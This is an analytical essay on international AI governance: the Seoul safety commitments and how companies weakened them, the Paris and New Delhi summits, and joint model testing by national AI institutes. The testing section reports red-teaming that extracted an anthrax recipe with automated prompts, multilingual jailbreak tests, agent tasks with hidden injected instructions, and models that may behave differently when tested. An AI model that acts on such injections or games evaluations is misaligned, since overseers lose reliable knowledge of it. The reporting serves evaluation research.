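Many experts were enthusiastic about the commitments at the time. In the British press release, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI called them "a crucial and historic step forward". Yoshua Bengio, a leading Canadian AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would have to follow. Officials chose favourable comments for their own announcement. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* considered the promise about as strong as one could hope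 for, short of every company adopting a specific policy. It added that hardly anyone checked what the existing safety policies said or whether companies followed them.

### Who published a framework

In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the companies that published safety policies. The forum post identifies the three that already had safety plans when they signed.

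| What the company did | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Had a safety plan before Seoul | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published a framework after Seoul | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original sixteen, have also published frameworks, which brings the total to twelve. British officials added more signatories in February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR's list also includes two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and Minimax, that agreed to the commitments but had published no framework.

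The seven companies that published safety policies after Seoul are the best evidence that the summit changed anyone's conduct. Three others had written theirs earlier, though the prospect of a summit may have helped prompt those too. The British government told Parliament that it had encouraged leading companies to publish safety policies before Bletchley. Anthropic's first policy dates from September 2023, less than two months before that summit.

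Publishing a framework did not necessarily fulfil the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, compared the companies' policies with the Seoul text just after the Paris deadline. It found that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part.

### How the promise to stop weakened

Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, describes the change in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic had previously committed to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would only consider pausing, and its decision would depend partly on what competitors were doing.

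One of the institute's reviewers thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Other companies had retreated too. OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and the reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had also backslid.

A company can reasonably argue for such a condition, because if it stops alone, a less careful rival may build the same system a few months later, and the world is no safer. The Seoul commitments could have removed this worry if every serious competitor had made the same promise and kept it. But the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the sixteen signatories, and some companies that did sign never wrote down where they would stop.

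The companies have given themselves something like the escalator clause that protected Britain in 1930. But the 1936 naval treaty required three months of consultation before a party could respond to an outsider's oversized ship, while the Seoul text only requires a company to explain its change publicly. If each company watches for signs that the others are relaxing their rules, one change can prompt the next without a meeting where they might agree to keep their rules in place.

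By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that these offers depended on several companies, including American and Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under identical terms that others could verify. Hughes had opened the Washington Conference by listing his own navy's ships for scrapping, but no AI company had offered to go first when the institute published its review in July 2026.

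### How outsiders grade the frameworks

The Seoul text gives no public body the job of checking the companies, so researchers and campaigners have taken it on. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility.

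Anthropic had the highest score, 34 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so companies could do much better with existing methods. Stelling and colleagues also found many commitments too vague for outsiders to judge whether a company had kept them, even though thresholds under the Seoul text are supposed to be checkable.

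The Future of Life Institute used a panel of seven experts instead of a points system. The experts reviewed evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Each final score was the average of their grades, out of a maximum of 4.3.

| Company | One of the original sixteen | Published framework | Grade for safety framework | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | 2.66 |
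| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | 1.32 |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu | Yes | No | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | 0.33 |

Signing at Seoul is by itself a poor guide to a company's performance. Z.ai, which signed, and Alibaba, which did not, have almost identical scores. Even the highest-scoring companies did badly on some basic points. The reviewers found that companies rarely attach numbers to their thresholds and that almost none obtains a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group. The company also disclosed that outsiders finished testing a model only after its own staff had used it widely for some time.

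The panel was not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own safeguards. These are good reasons to be cautious about the exact grades, but they matter less for the finding that companies weakened their promises, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new policies.

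### Agreement on words and on conduct

Bletchley and Seoul did well at establishing shared terms. The companies' definition of frontier AI at Seoul closely follows the one governments had agreed at Bletchley, just as the destroyer limits from the failed Geneva conference of 1927 reappeared in the treaty of 1930. The frameworks that companies promised to write now extend beyond that promise because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, new laws increasingly build them into reporting requirements. Supporters of the summits can fairly say that the companies' earlier agreement to write the frameworks gave lawmakers something to work with.

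The result on conduct, the first of the three tests, is mixed. Seven companies published frameworks they did not have before, but four of the most important later weakened their promises to stop. Jimmy Pham of The Midas Project warned that companies were enjoying the reputational benefits of safety promises without keeping them. That criticism fits Mistral, which signed but published nothing, better than it fits Anthropic, which had the most detailed framework and openly announced its retreat. Calling the commitments empty also goes too far, because the promises that companies later weakened must have had some content.

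The United States attended both summits and signed every government text. China agreed to the Bletchley Park text but did not sign at Seoul, though it attended. The other governments at Seoul could not tell from the missing signature whether China was leaving the process, waiting, or declining only that document. Japan, by contrast, had told the other naval powers in 1934 what it wanted and when its obligations would end.

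The third test is whether governments learned more about each other's plans. They learned something about companies' plans, but the information went out of date quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy between February and May 2026, and a fifth later. An American naval planner in 1922 could work out the maximum size of Japan's battle fleet fourteen years ahead. By contrast, a Chinese official who studied Anthropic's policy in February 2026 would have had to read it again in April. American officials had even less to study, since Zhipu, 01.AI and Minimax had published no framework.

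## Did the Paris and New Delhi summits expose divisions?

The Paris summit exposed a division between governments that the New Delhi summit probably hid. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on AI that China and about sixty other countries accepted. A year later, in New Delhi, all three signed, but the text had changed and American policy apparently had not. Britain and the United States, by contrast, did settle their quarrel over cruisers between 1927 and 1930.

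### From safety to "action"

Britain had called the Bletchley meeting the AI Safety Summit. France called its own the AI Action Summit and widened the subject to jobs, energy and investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion fund for European AI.

Safety became a marginal part of the programme at the Paris summit. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes researchers presenting work on security threats in hotels around the city. Delegates discussed the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of Bletchley, in a back room. The opening speaker called existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, science fiction.

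Sixteen companies had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. Those frameworks were also presented in the hotels and were largely absent from the main programme. Ministers at Seoul had also hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready by then, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds.

Ó hÉigeartaigh admits he had expected France to respect what Bletchley started, and he seems disappointed. France had reasons for its choice. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, from a Washington research institute, notes that Britain had capped its summit at 100 people, while France brought in more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. The larger summit made consensus much harder but helped France attract investors. It also suited many guests, because countries with no frontier AI company have little to offer in a discussion about testing frontier models but do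 have workers who may lose their jobs.

### What the Paris statement contained

The English text of the statement on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada lists six priorities: wider access to AI, open and trustworthy systems, innovation without a few firms dominating the market, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability, and international cooperation.

Parts of the Paris statement were practical. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya, founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and wanted a network of similar bodies to study employment. These measures are easier to verify than most summit promises because anyone can check whether the platform and the observatories exist.

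The statement contains much less about danger. It commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "notes" the voluntary commitments that companies made there. The word "risks" appears once, in a sentence about information integrity (the problem of false or manipulated information).

The Élysée, the French president's office, first listed 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories in its *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). It said more might join, according to the news agency reporters Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, and the later figure of 61 countries is probably the best final count.

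Of the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, 22 signed in Paris on the day. The six that did not were Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United States. China, which had agreed at Bletchley but not signed at Seoul, signed in Paris.

### Why the United States and Britain refused

A government spokesperson briefly explained Britain's decision not to sign, saying that the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with "harder questions around national security", HCAMag reported. The spokesperson added that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson also told reporters that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest, but that does not explain the decision,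 since the same is true of every government.

The United States gave no formal reason at the time for refusing to sign the statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety", and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. His speech suggests that the Americans thought the whole project too restrictive, whereas Britain, which also refused to sign, had complained that the statement was too weak on governance and security.

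Observers suggested two more specific American objections. One was to the language on diversity and inclusion, which conflicted with the new administration's policies. The other was to any mention of existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations, which Washington had insisted on leaving out, according to a report in *The Times* cited by Ó hÉigeartaigh. The final text omits existential risk, but it discusses AI and the environment and reaffirms a commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel.

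The UN passages look like the more serious obstacle. In February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against that panel in the General Assembly, according to Global Times' *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026). The newspaper is owned by the Chinese state and is not a neutral source on American motives, but the vote is consistent with the report in *The Times*.

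The way France prepared the statement left little room for compromise at the summit. Three days before it opened, officials in Brussels sent European governments the text "to be adopted" in Paris, with a small change to the title (Council of the European Union, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). The leaders in Paris had two days and could only sign or decline, whereas the delegates at Washington in 1921 had twelve weeks to argue about Hughes's list of ships and used the time to save the *Mutsu*.

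### New Delhi

India named its meeting the AI Impact Summit, and the crowd grew again, to 600,000 recorded participants. The declaration has seven pillars, which the hosts called chakras:

1. Developing people's skills
2. Using AI to widen access and empower people socially
3. Trustworthy AI systems
4. Energy efficiency
5. AI in science
6. Making AI resources more widely available
7. Economic growth and social good

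Under these headings, the non-binding declaration refers to voluntary principles and guides, including a "playbook" for training workers and another for building resilient AI infrastructure, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*.

Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists the European Union among 88 countries that adopted the declaration, but India's IT minister counted 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). IANS reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala signed late, which would bring the minister's count to 89 countries, one fewer than the Indian foreign ministry lists.

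The signatories included the United States, Britain, China, France and Russia, according to The Pioneer. These are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and they often disagree. Russia had not been at Bletchley. Israel and Saudi Arabia, both missing from the first Paris list, also signed.

Comparing the texts of successive summits gives some idea of what governments had stopped asking for, but only the drafts would show exactly what India removed to get the American and British signatures.

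| Summit | What the governments' main text offers on severe risk |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | An acknowledgement that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul (ministers) | A plan to identify thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris | Praise for the earlier summits and a sentence on information integrity |
| New Delhi | Trustworthy AI as one of seven pillars, with voluntary measures |

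France had already dropped most of the safety content, so India did not need to remove any limits or thresholds. It seems instead to have asked less of governments. Millennium Post's *AI for All* quotes the signatories' promise to "foster shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty". They refer to "existing international and other initiatives" and only note the summit's own initiatives. A government that opposed UN involvement or new regulation could sign this without changing what it was doing.

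Britain's signing of the New Delhi declaration casts some doubt on its explanation for refusing to sign in Paris. Britain had objected that the Paris statement was too vague on governance and too weak on national security, but the New Delhi declaration was hardly an improvement, since none of its seven pillars concerns national security. Britain may have decided that a second refusal would be rude to India, or it may have wanted to avoid opposing Washington in 2025. Its stated reason was probably sincere but incomplete.

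American conduct is even less consistent with a change of mind. The United States voted against the UN panel in the same month that it endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It also did not back the latest International AI Safety Report, according to Chatham House.

In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) see the New Delhi summit as a continuation of Paris, with both hosts moving away from safety and governance towards innovation and national AI champions. They credit India with opening the summit to people without invitations and giving "middle powers", countries other than the United States and China, a larger role. But the summit clashed with the Chinese Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. Campaign groups had no part in the main discussions on the day the heads of the big technology companies attended. Researchers discussed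 safety at separate events, as they had in Paris.

### What a signature is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows why 90 signatures may change expectations very little. Suppose an observer believes there is a 60 per cent chance that a certain state will show restraint by holding back a system it considers too dangerous. The state then has to decide whether to sign a vague declaration. Suppose also that 95 per cent of restrained states sign such declarations, as do 90 per cent of the others.

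Imagine 100 states like this one:

1. Sixty are restrained, and 57 of them sign.
2. Forty are not, and 36 of them sign.
3. Of the 93 that sign, 57 are restrained, which is 61 per cent.
4. Of the seven that refuse, three are restrained, which is 43 per cent.

The observer's initial estimate of 60 per cent changes by only one point after a signature. It changes by 17 points after a refusal, because so few states refuse. These revisions follow Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. The size of the revision depends on how differently the two kinds of state behave.

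Now suppose the state makes a concession that leaves it worse off, such as destroying something valuable or letting rivals inspect it. If 80 per cent of restrained states would do this but only 30 per cent of other states would, the concession is much better evidence of restraint.

| What the state does | Restrained states that do it | Other states that do it | Belief in restraint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
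| Signs a vague text | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| Refuses a vague text | 5% | 10% | 43% |
| Makes a costly concession | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Declines to make the concession | 20% | 70% | 30% |

The state would have to sign about eighteen vague texts to raise the observer's belief as much as one concession does, and even that assumes each signature is a new decision. At one summit a year, signing that many would take until the 2040s.

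The weakest assumption is that a refusal is related to restraint. States also refuse for other reasons, such as a phrase that offends voters at home, a dispute with the host or a new government that wants to look different from the last one. Suppose one state in ten, restrained or not, refuses for such a reason, while the rest behave as before. A refusal then lowers the belief only to 53 per cent, while a signature still raises it to 61 per cent.

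A refusal to sign can even suggest that a state is restrained. If Britain told the truth in Paris, it refused because the text was too weak. If restrained states are less willing to sign vague texts, so that, for example, 10 per cent of them refuse compared with 5 per cent of other states, a refusal would raise the estimated probability that a state is restrained from 60 to 75 per cent.

This weakens the hope that summits will create shared expectations. Two officials can see the same refusal, start from the same estimate of 60 per cent and end up at 43 and 75 per cent because they disagree about why states refuse. A clear public explanation would bring their estimates closer together. Britain gave a partial explanation, and the United States gave none.

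The figures for concessions may also be too generous. In 1921 Hughes offered to scrap American battleships that Congress was unlikely to pay for, so an unrestrained government might have made the same offer. If 60 per cent of the other states would make a concession because they would lose little by it, the concession raises the belief only to 67 per cent.

A country's restraint can also change. The United States signed every government text at Bletchley and Seoul under President Joe Biden, then refused to sign the Paris statement three weeks after Donald Trump replaced him. Foreign officials who had been judging American restraint by the country's conduct since 2023 would have had to start their assessment again.

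### A quarrel like 1927 or an exit like 1935?

The British refusal looks like a milder version of the 1927 Geneva conference, when two friendly governments both wanted limits but quarrelled over cruisers. In Paris, Britain accepted the general aim, objected to the terms and went on working with the other side. But the 1927 quarrel was about numbers. Everyone knew that Britain wanted 70 cruisers, so its acceptance of 50 in 1929 was a clear concession. Britain never said in Paris what would have counted as enough "practical clarity", so its signature a year later does not show whether it had gained something or given something up.

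The American refusal had more in common with Japan's behaviour in 1935. Japan objected to the ratio itself, and Vance objected to making safety the subject of the summit. Each country had changed its policy before the meeting and merely made the change public there, so the other governments could not have kept its support by redrafting a few sentences.

Still, Japan was leaving a system of binding limits, so its departure freed it to build ships that the treaties had prohibited. The United States had no such obligations in Paris, and its refusal did not free American companies to do anything new. Japan had the weaker navy and demanded equality, while the United States had the strongest AI companies and wanted to keep its lead. Japan also gave two years' notice and stayed away, whereas the United States returned within a year and signed.

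Even with the return, nobody in New Delhi made a concession comparable to the cruisers that Britain and the United States gave up at the London conference of 1930.

The public refusals at Paris embarrassed France and led newspapers to report a split, but the damage seems to have been limited. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that British and American work on testing models was continuing after the summit. The failure at Geneva in 1927 did far more harm to British-American relations. Paris mostly showed other governments early, and with fairly little harm, that American policy had changed.

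### The other forums of 2026

Governments did not always divide along the same lines at other AI meetings in 2026. In February, a summit on the responsible use of military AI met in A Coruña, Spain, as part of a separate series that began in The Hague in 2023. Only about a third of the countries present signed its declaration, which was also non-binding. The United States and China did not sign it, though both signed a voluntary text on civilian AI that same month. Of the two subjects, military AI is closer to the battleships that the naval conferences dealt with.

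When the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Évian in France on 15–17 June, the allies disagreed with one another. *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* (Scott, 2026) reports that the United States, the European Union and Canada had each announced a different AI policy in the first four days of the month. The United States wanted to preserve its dominance, while the EU and Canada wanted to depend less on American companies.

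Three days before the Évian meeting, the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two most advanced models on national security grounds, a ban that lasted about eighteen days, according to the newsletter AI Central's *Tug-of-War*. At Évian, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI argued for an American-led coalition in which only "trusted partners" would have access to frontier models. Clubic's *Face au protectionnisme du G7, la Chine déroule sa vision pour l'IA* reports that Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, both worried that Washington could cut off their access overnight. The leaders reached no agreement on access.

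China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, chose the last day of the G7 summit to promote a world organisation for AI cooperation that any country could join. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) presents the two offers as diverging visions of how to govern AI. China's openness also benefits its companies commercially. They give away many of their models, and a study cited by Clubic found that these accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, slightly more than American models did.

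China launched the organisation in Shanghai in July, around the time of its annual World AI Conference, with 29 founding members. The leaders of Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Thailand attended the conference, according to *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026). The United States already had its own group, Pax Silica, which had grown to 24 members by late June. Pax Silica deals with the supply of chips, minerals and energy, while the Chinese organisation deals with standards, regulation and help for poorer countries.

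A country could therefore join both groups without contradicting itself, but only Kazakhstan has. A person familiar with the American position took this as a sign that most Pax Silica members had declined to back China. That is plausible, though each power presumably approached its friends first. Either way, a government that belongs to only one group has fewer chances to hear what the other group is planning.

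The United Nations offered a place where both sides could meet. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6–7 July, fulfilling one of the commitments in the Paris statement. Global Times cites a Nikkei Asia report that China has taken an active part in UN talks on AI since 2024, while Washington has generally shown little interest. American representatives have said that the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI and that they would rather work with "like-minded nations". Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that by mid-September 2026 President Trump was also resisting calls for stricter AI regulation, claiming that it could let China overtake the United States. The refusal in Paris fits that view, and the voluntary declaration in New Delhi did not conflict with it.

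## Can joint testing by AI institutes build shared expectations?

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025, but both stayed in a smaller group of governments whose scientists test AI models together. If several governments test the same model in the same way, they can all learn what it can do, and each will know that the others have learned it. To have a shared expectation, they would also need to know what each government will do about the result.

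### What an AI institute does

An AI institute tests what a model can do, including things its developer has tried to prevent. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a team at the British institute trying to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. When direct requests failed, the team used a program to send thousands of prompts until the chatbot produced a recipe. The institute, which has about 100 employees, has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It reports such weaknesses to the companies, which try to fix them.

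The British government has given its institute £360 million, while the American one will receive about $10 million this year. The British figure probably covers several years, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up similar institutes.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of the statement of intent attached to the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy supported the Seoul Declaration but have no seats of their own, while Kenya is a member even though it was not part of the declaration. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to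 Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the meeting produced a mission statement and more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content.

Members met again in Paris in February 2025, Vancouver in July and San Diego in December. When they met in Seoul in July 2026, the Network still had the same ten members. The United States has therefore stayed in the Network through a change of president that disrupted the summits, although China has never been a member.

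### "Safety" disappears from the names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year. In December 2025 the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes this change to "evolving priorities" and announces that Britain will coordinate the group.

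The British institute's new name suggests a narrower interest in threats such as weapons and hacking, but the anthrax test shows that it still works on some of the worst dangers discussed at Bletchley.

The American change goes further. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops technical standards. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has instructed it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI and to help industry write voluntary standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the aim of CAISI's work in the Network as promoting practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The British government's announcement of the new name is about public trust and adoption and does not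 mention authoritarian influence.

NIST has also dropped "Safety" from the name of its consortium of outside organisations. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, the consortium will now promote the use of American AI, but one of its six groups will work on chemical and biological security. American officials are evidently still studying dangerous uses of AI, even if they prefer to talk about innovation. Every member could probably accept the word "measurement".

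### Three institutes test one model

The Network has published three joint exercises.

| | Maths and reading | Languages | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results presented | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Led by | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Four, unnamed |
| United States among the listed participants | Yes | No | No |

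In the autumn of 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave the same public tests to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, says the institutes wanted to compare their methods more than to learn about the model. One test was a set of school maths problems. Another was a reading test that included unanswerable questions, to see whether the model would invent answers.

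| Test | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, first result (% correct) | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Maths, after joint debugging (% correct) | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading (F1 score, %) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples before each maths problem, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight. Singapore's result was still 6.5 points below the American one. The institutes shared their code and the model's answers, and found that they had set different length limits and extracted the final answers differently. A model reasoning correctly towards an answer of 42 could be marked wrong because it reached a short limit before writing the answer down, but marked right under a longer limit. After the institutes corrected for this, the American and Singaporean scores were almost the same.

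The reading scores differed because the institutes prompted the model differently. Britain and Singapore used basic instructions, while the Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their prompts. The American F1 score was 9.4 points higher than the British one. An F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. If the correct answer is "Charles Evans Hughes" and the model writes "Charles Evans Hughes of New York", half of its words are correct and none of the correct words are missing, which gives an F1 score of 67 per cent.

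Either approach is reasonable, since basic instructions better reflect what an ordinary user would get and careful prompting shows what a skilled user could get. But the choice would matter a great deal if governments attached consequences to the score. If they had agreed to restrict any model that scored at least 80 per cent, the American institute would have reported that Llama had reached the threshold, and the other two would have reported that it had not.

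### Ten languages and one copyright law

*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) presented the language exercise in Paris. Every member of the network except the United States appears in the full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The change of administration in January 2025 may explain the American absence, although the US institute, CAISI, later hosted the San Diego meeting.

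The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether two models would help with crime, invasions of privacy or copyright violations, and whether "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around safeguards, would work on them. Human graders found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but on privacy the English answers were 8 to 14 percentage points worse than those in the best other language.

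The exercise also tested whether an AI model could do the grading, which would be much cheaper than using people. The model disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers, 15 per cent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin ones. It often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. One question was how to run a DNA test on a named man's hair. The AI grader approved the reply because it was factual and mentioned legal advice, while the human grader thought it encouraged the test. A government that relied on the AI grader could infer a difference in safety that came only from the grading.

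Canada's institute found a legal difference when it judged the Cantonese answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone violate the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. In Canada that copyright had expired at the start of 2016, so a helpful answer could fail the common test without breaking Canadian law. Better grading could not solve this problem, because even institutes that agree on a translation can't agree on what counts as a violation where their countries' laws differ.

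### Agents and repeated attempts

The agent exercise was the Network's largest at the time. The European Commission announced it during the Vancouver meeting in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Agents are AI programs that plan and carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led tests for fraud and leaks of private information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden harmful instruction.

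According to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, the agents behaved safely in only about 40 per cent of the English tasks. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. The two AI graders' judgements differed from people's in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases.

Britain led the cybersecurity tests, in which the British, Australian and European Union teams gave two models 119 hacking puzzles. The teams agreed on a common set-up and then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the text a model could process in each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), helped the models solve almost no extra puzzles. But making the answers more random worsened one model's results and hardly affected the other's. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and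 colleagues, 2026) names Model E as the sensitive one, while the British institute's summary names Model F, presumably because the labels were swapped in one of the two documents.

Repeated attempts raised a more serious question. Model F solved 45 of the 79 easier puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others, so its score depended on how the testers counted. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a puzzle each time:

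- Its average score is 20 per cent.
- Its chance of solving the puzzle at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

A company that wants a reliable assistant should look at the lower number, but a government worried about hackers should look at the higher one, because hackers can keep trying. Two governments could agree on every result and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

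### What the members could agree to write down

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of consensus, which appear in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most are basic scientific practice, such as giving tests a clear purpose, reporting uncertainty and making the work repeatable by others. One point, that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, reflects the language exercise.

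The members and companies at San Diego left five questions open:

1. Should a test start from a theory of how an ability could cause harm?
2. What should evaluators test first when money and time are short?
3. How much should they publish?
4. How flexible should a standard report template be?
5. How should they test a whole AI system, not only the model inside it?

Publication is difficult because other institutes need the details of a test to repeat it, but the details of a test on biological weapons could help someone build a weapon. Without a common template, governments may find it hard to compare reports.

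Five months later, at the Seoul meeting, the Network completed its first guidance document. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is mainly for evaluators outside government. It warns them against improving their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, which is like letting a student practise on the actual exam. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test. It also recommends checking AI graders against human ones and keeping complete records.

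The guidance deals with only one of the two causes of disagreement in the 2024 exercise. Under it, evaluators comparing models should always score answers the same way, which would prevent the mistake in the maths test. But they may use different prompts to find out what each model can do at its best. Two institutes could follow the guidance and still get reading scores nine points apart, though their records should make it easier to see why.

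The document leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of human "uplift", which measure whether people do a task better with AI than with, for example, an internet search. These are the tests most relevant to the dangers that ministers named at Seoul in 2024, such as AI helping terrorists obtain chemical weapons. The Network seems to have started with the easiest subject, which is sensible for a first document, and it plans to work on agents next.

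Three members have since proposed answers to the open questions, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, and France about setting priorities. Canada argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding sensitive material on weapons and hacking. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute accepts that evaluators with different interests will have different disclosure rules.

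### A shared account of the evidence

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit, and the British institute provides its secretariat. According to the announcement of the International AI Safety Report (2026), more than 100 independent experts write the text under Yoshua Bengio, with support from an advisory panel. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, OECD and UN, nominate the panel's members. Governments therefore take part through the panel but do not write the report.

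The 2026 edition found that AI had improved rapidly in mathematics, coding and autonomous work but still failed at some simple tasks. Companies had added safeguards to several new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The announcement does not describe where the experts disagreed, which would be useful to know because governments must decide how much uncertainty to accept when testing cannot rule out such a risk.

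Some models can now detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. If they do, ten institutes could agree on a result and all be wrong about how the model behaves in ordinary use. Limits on battleship weight did not have this problem, because a ship weighs the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it.

Chatham House noted that the United States did not back the report's 2026 edition. American officials may still believe most of it, but other governments can't assume so. This makes the report a weaker basis for shared expectations than its long list of experts suggests.

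### Who lets the testers in

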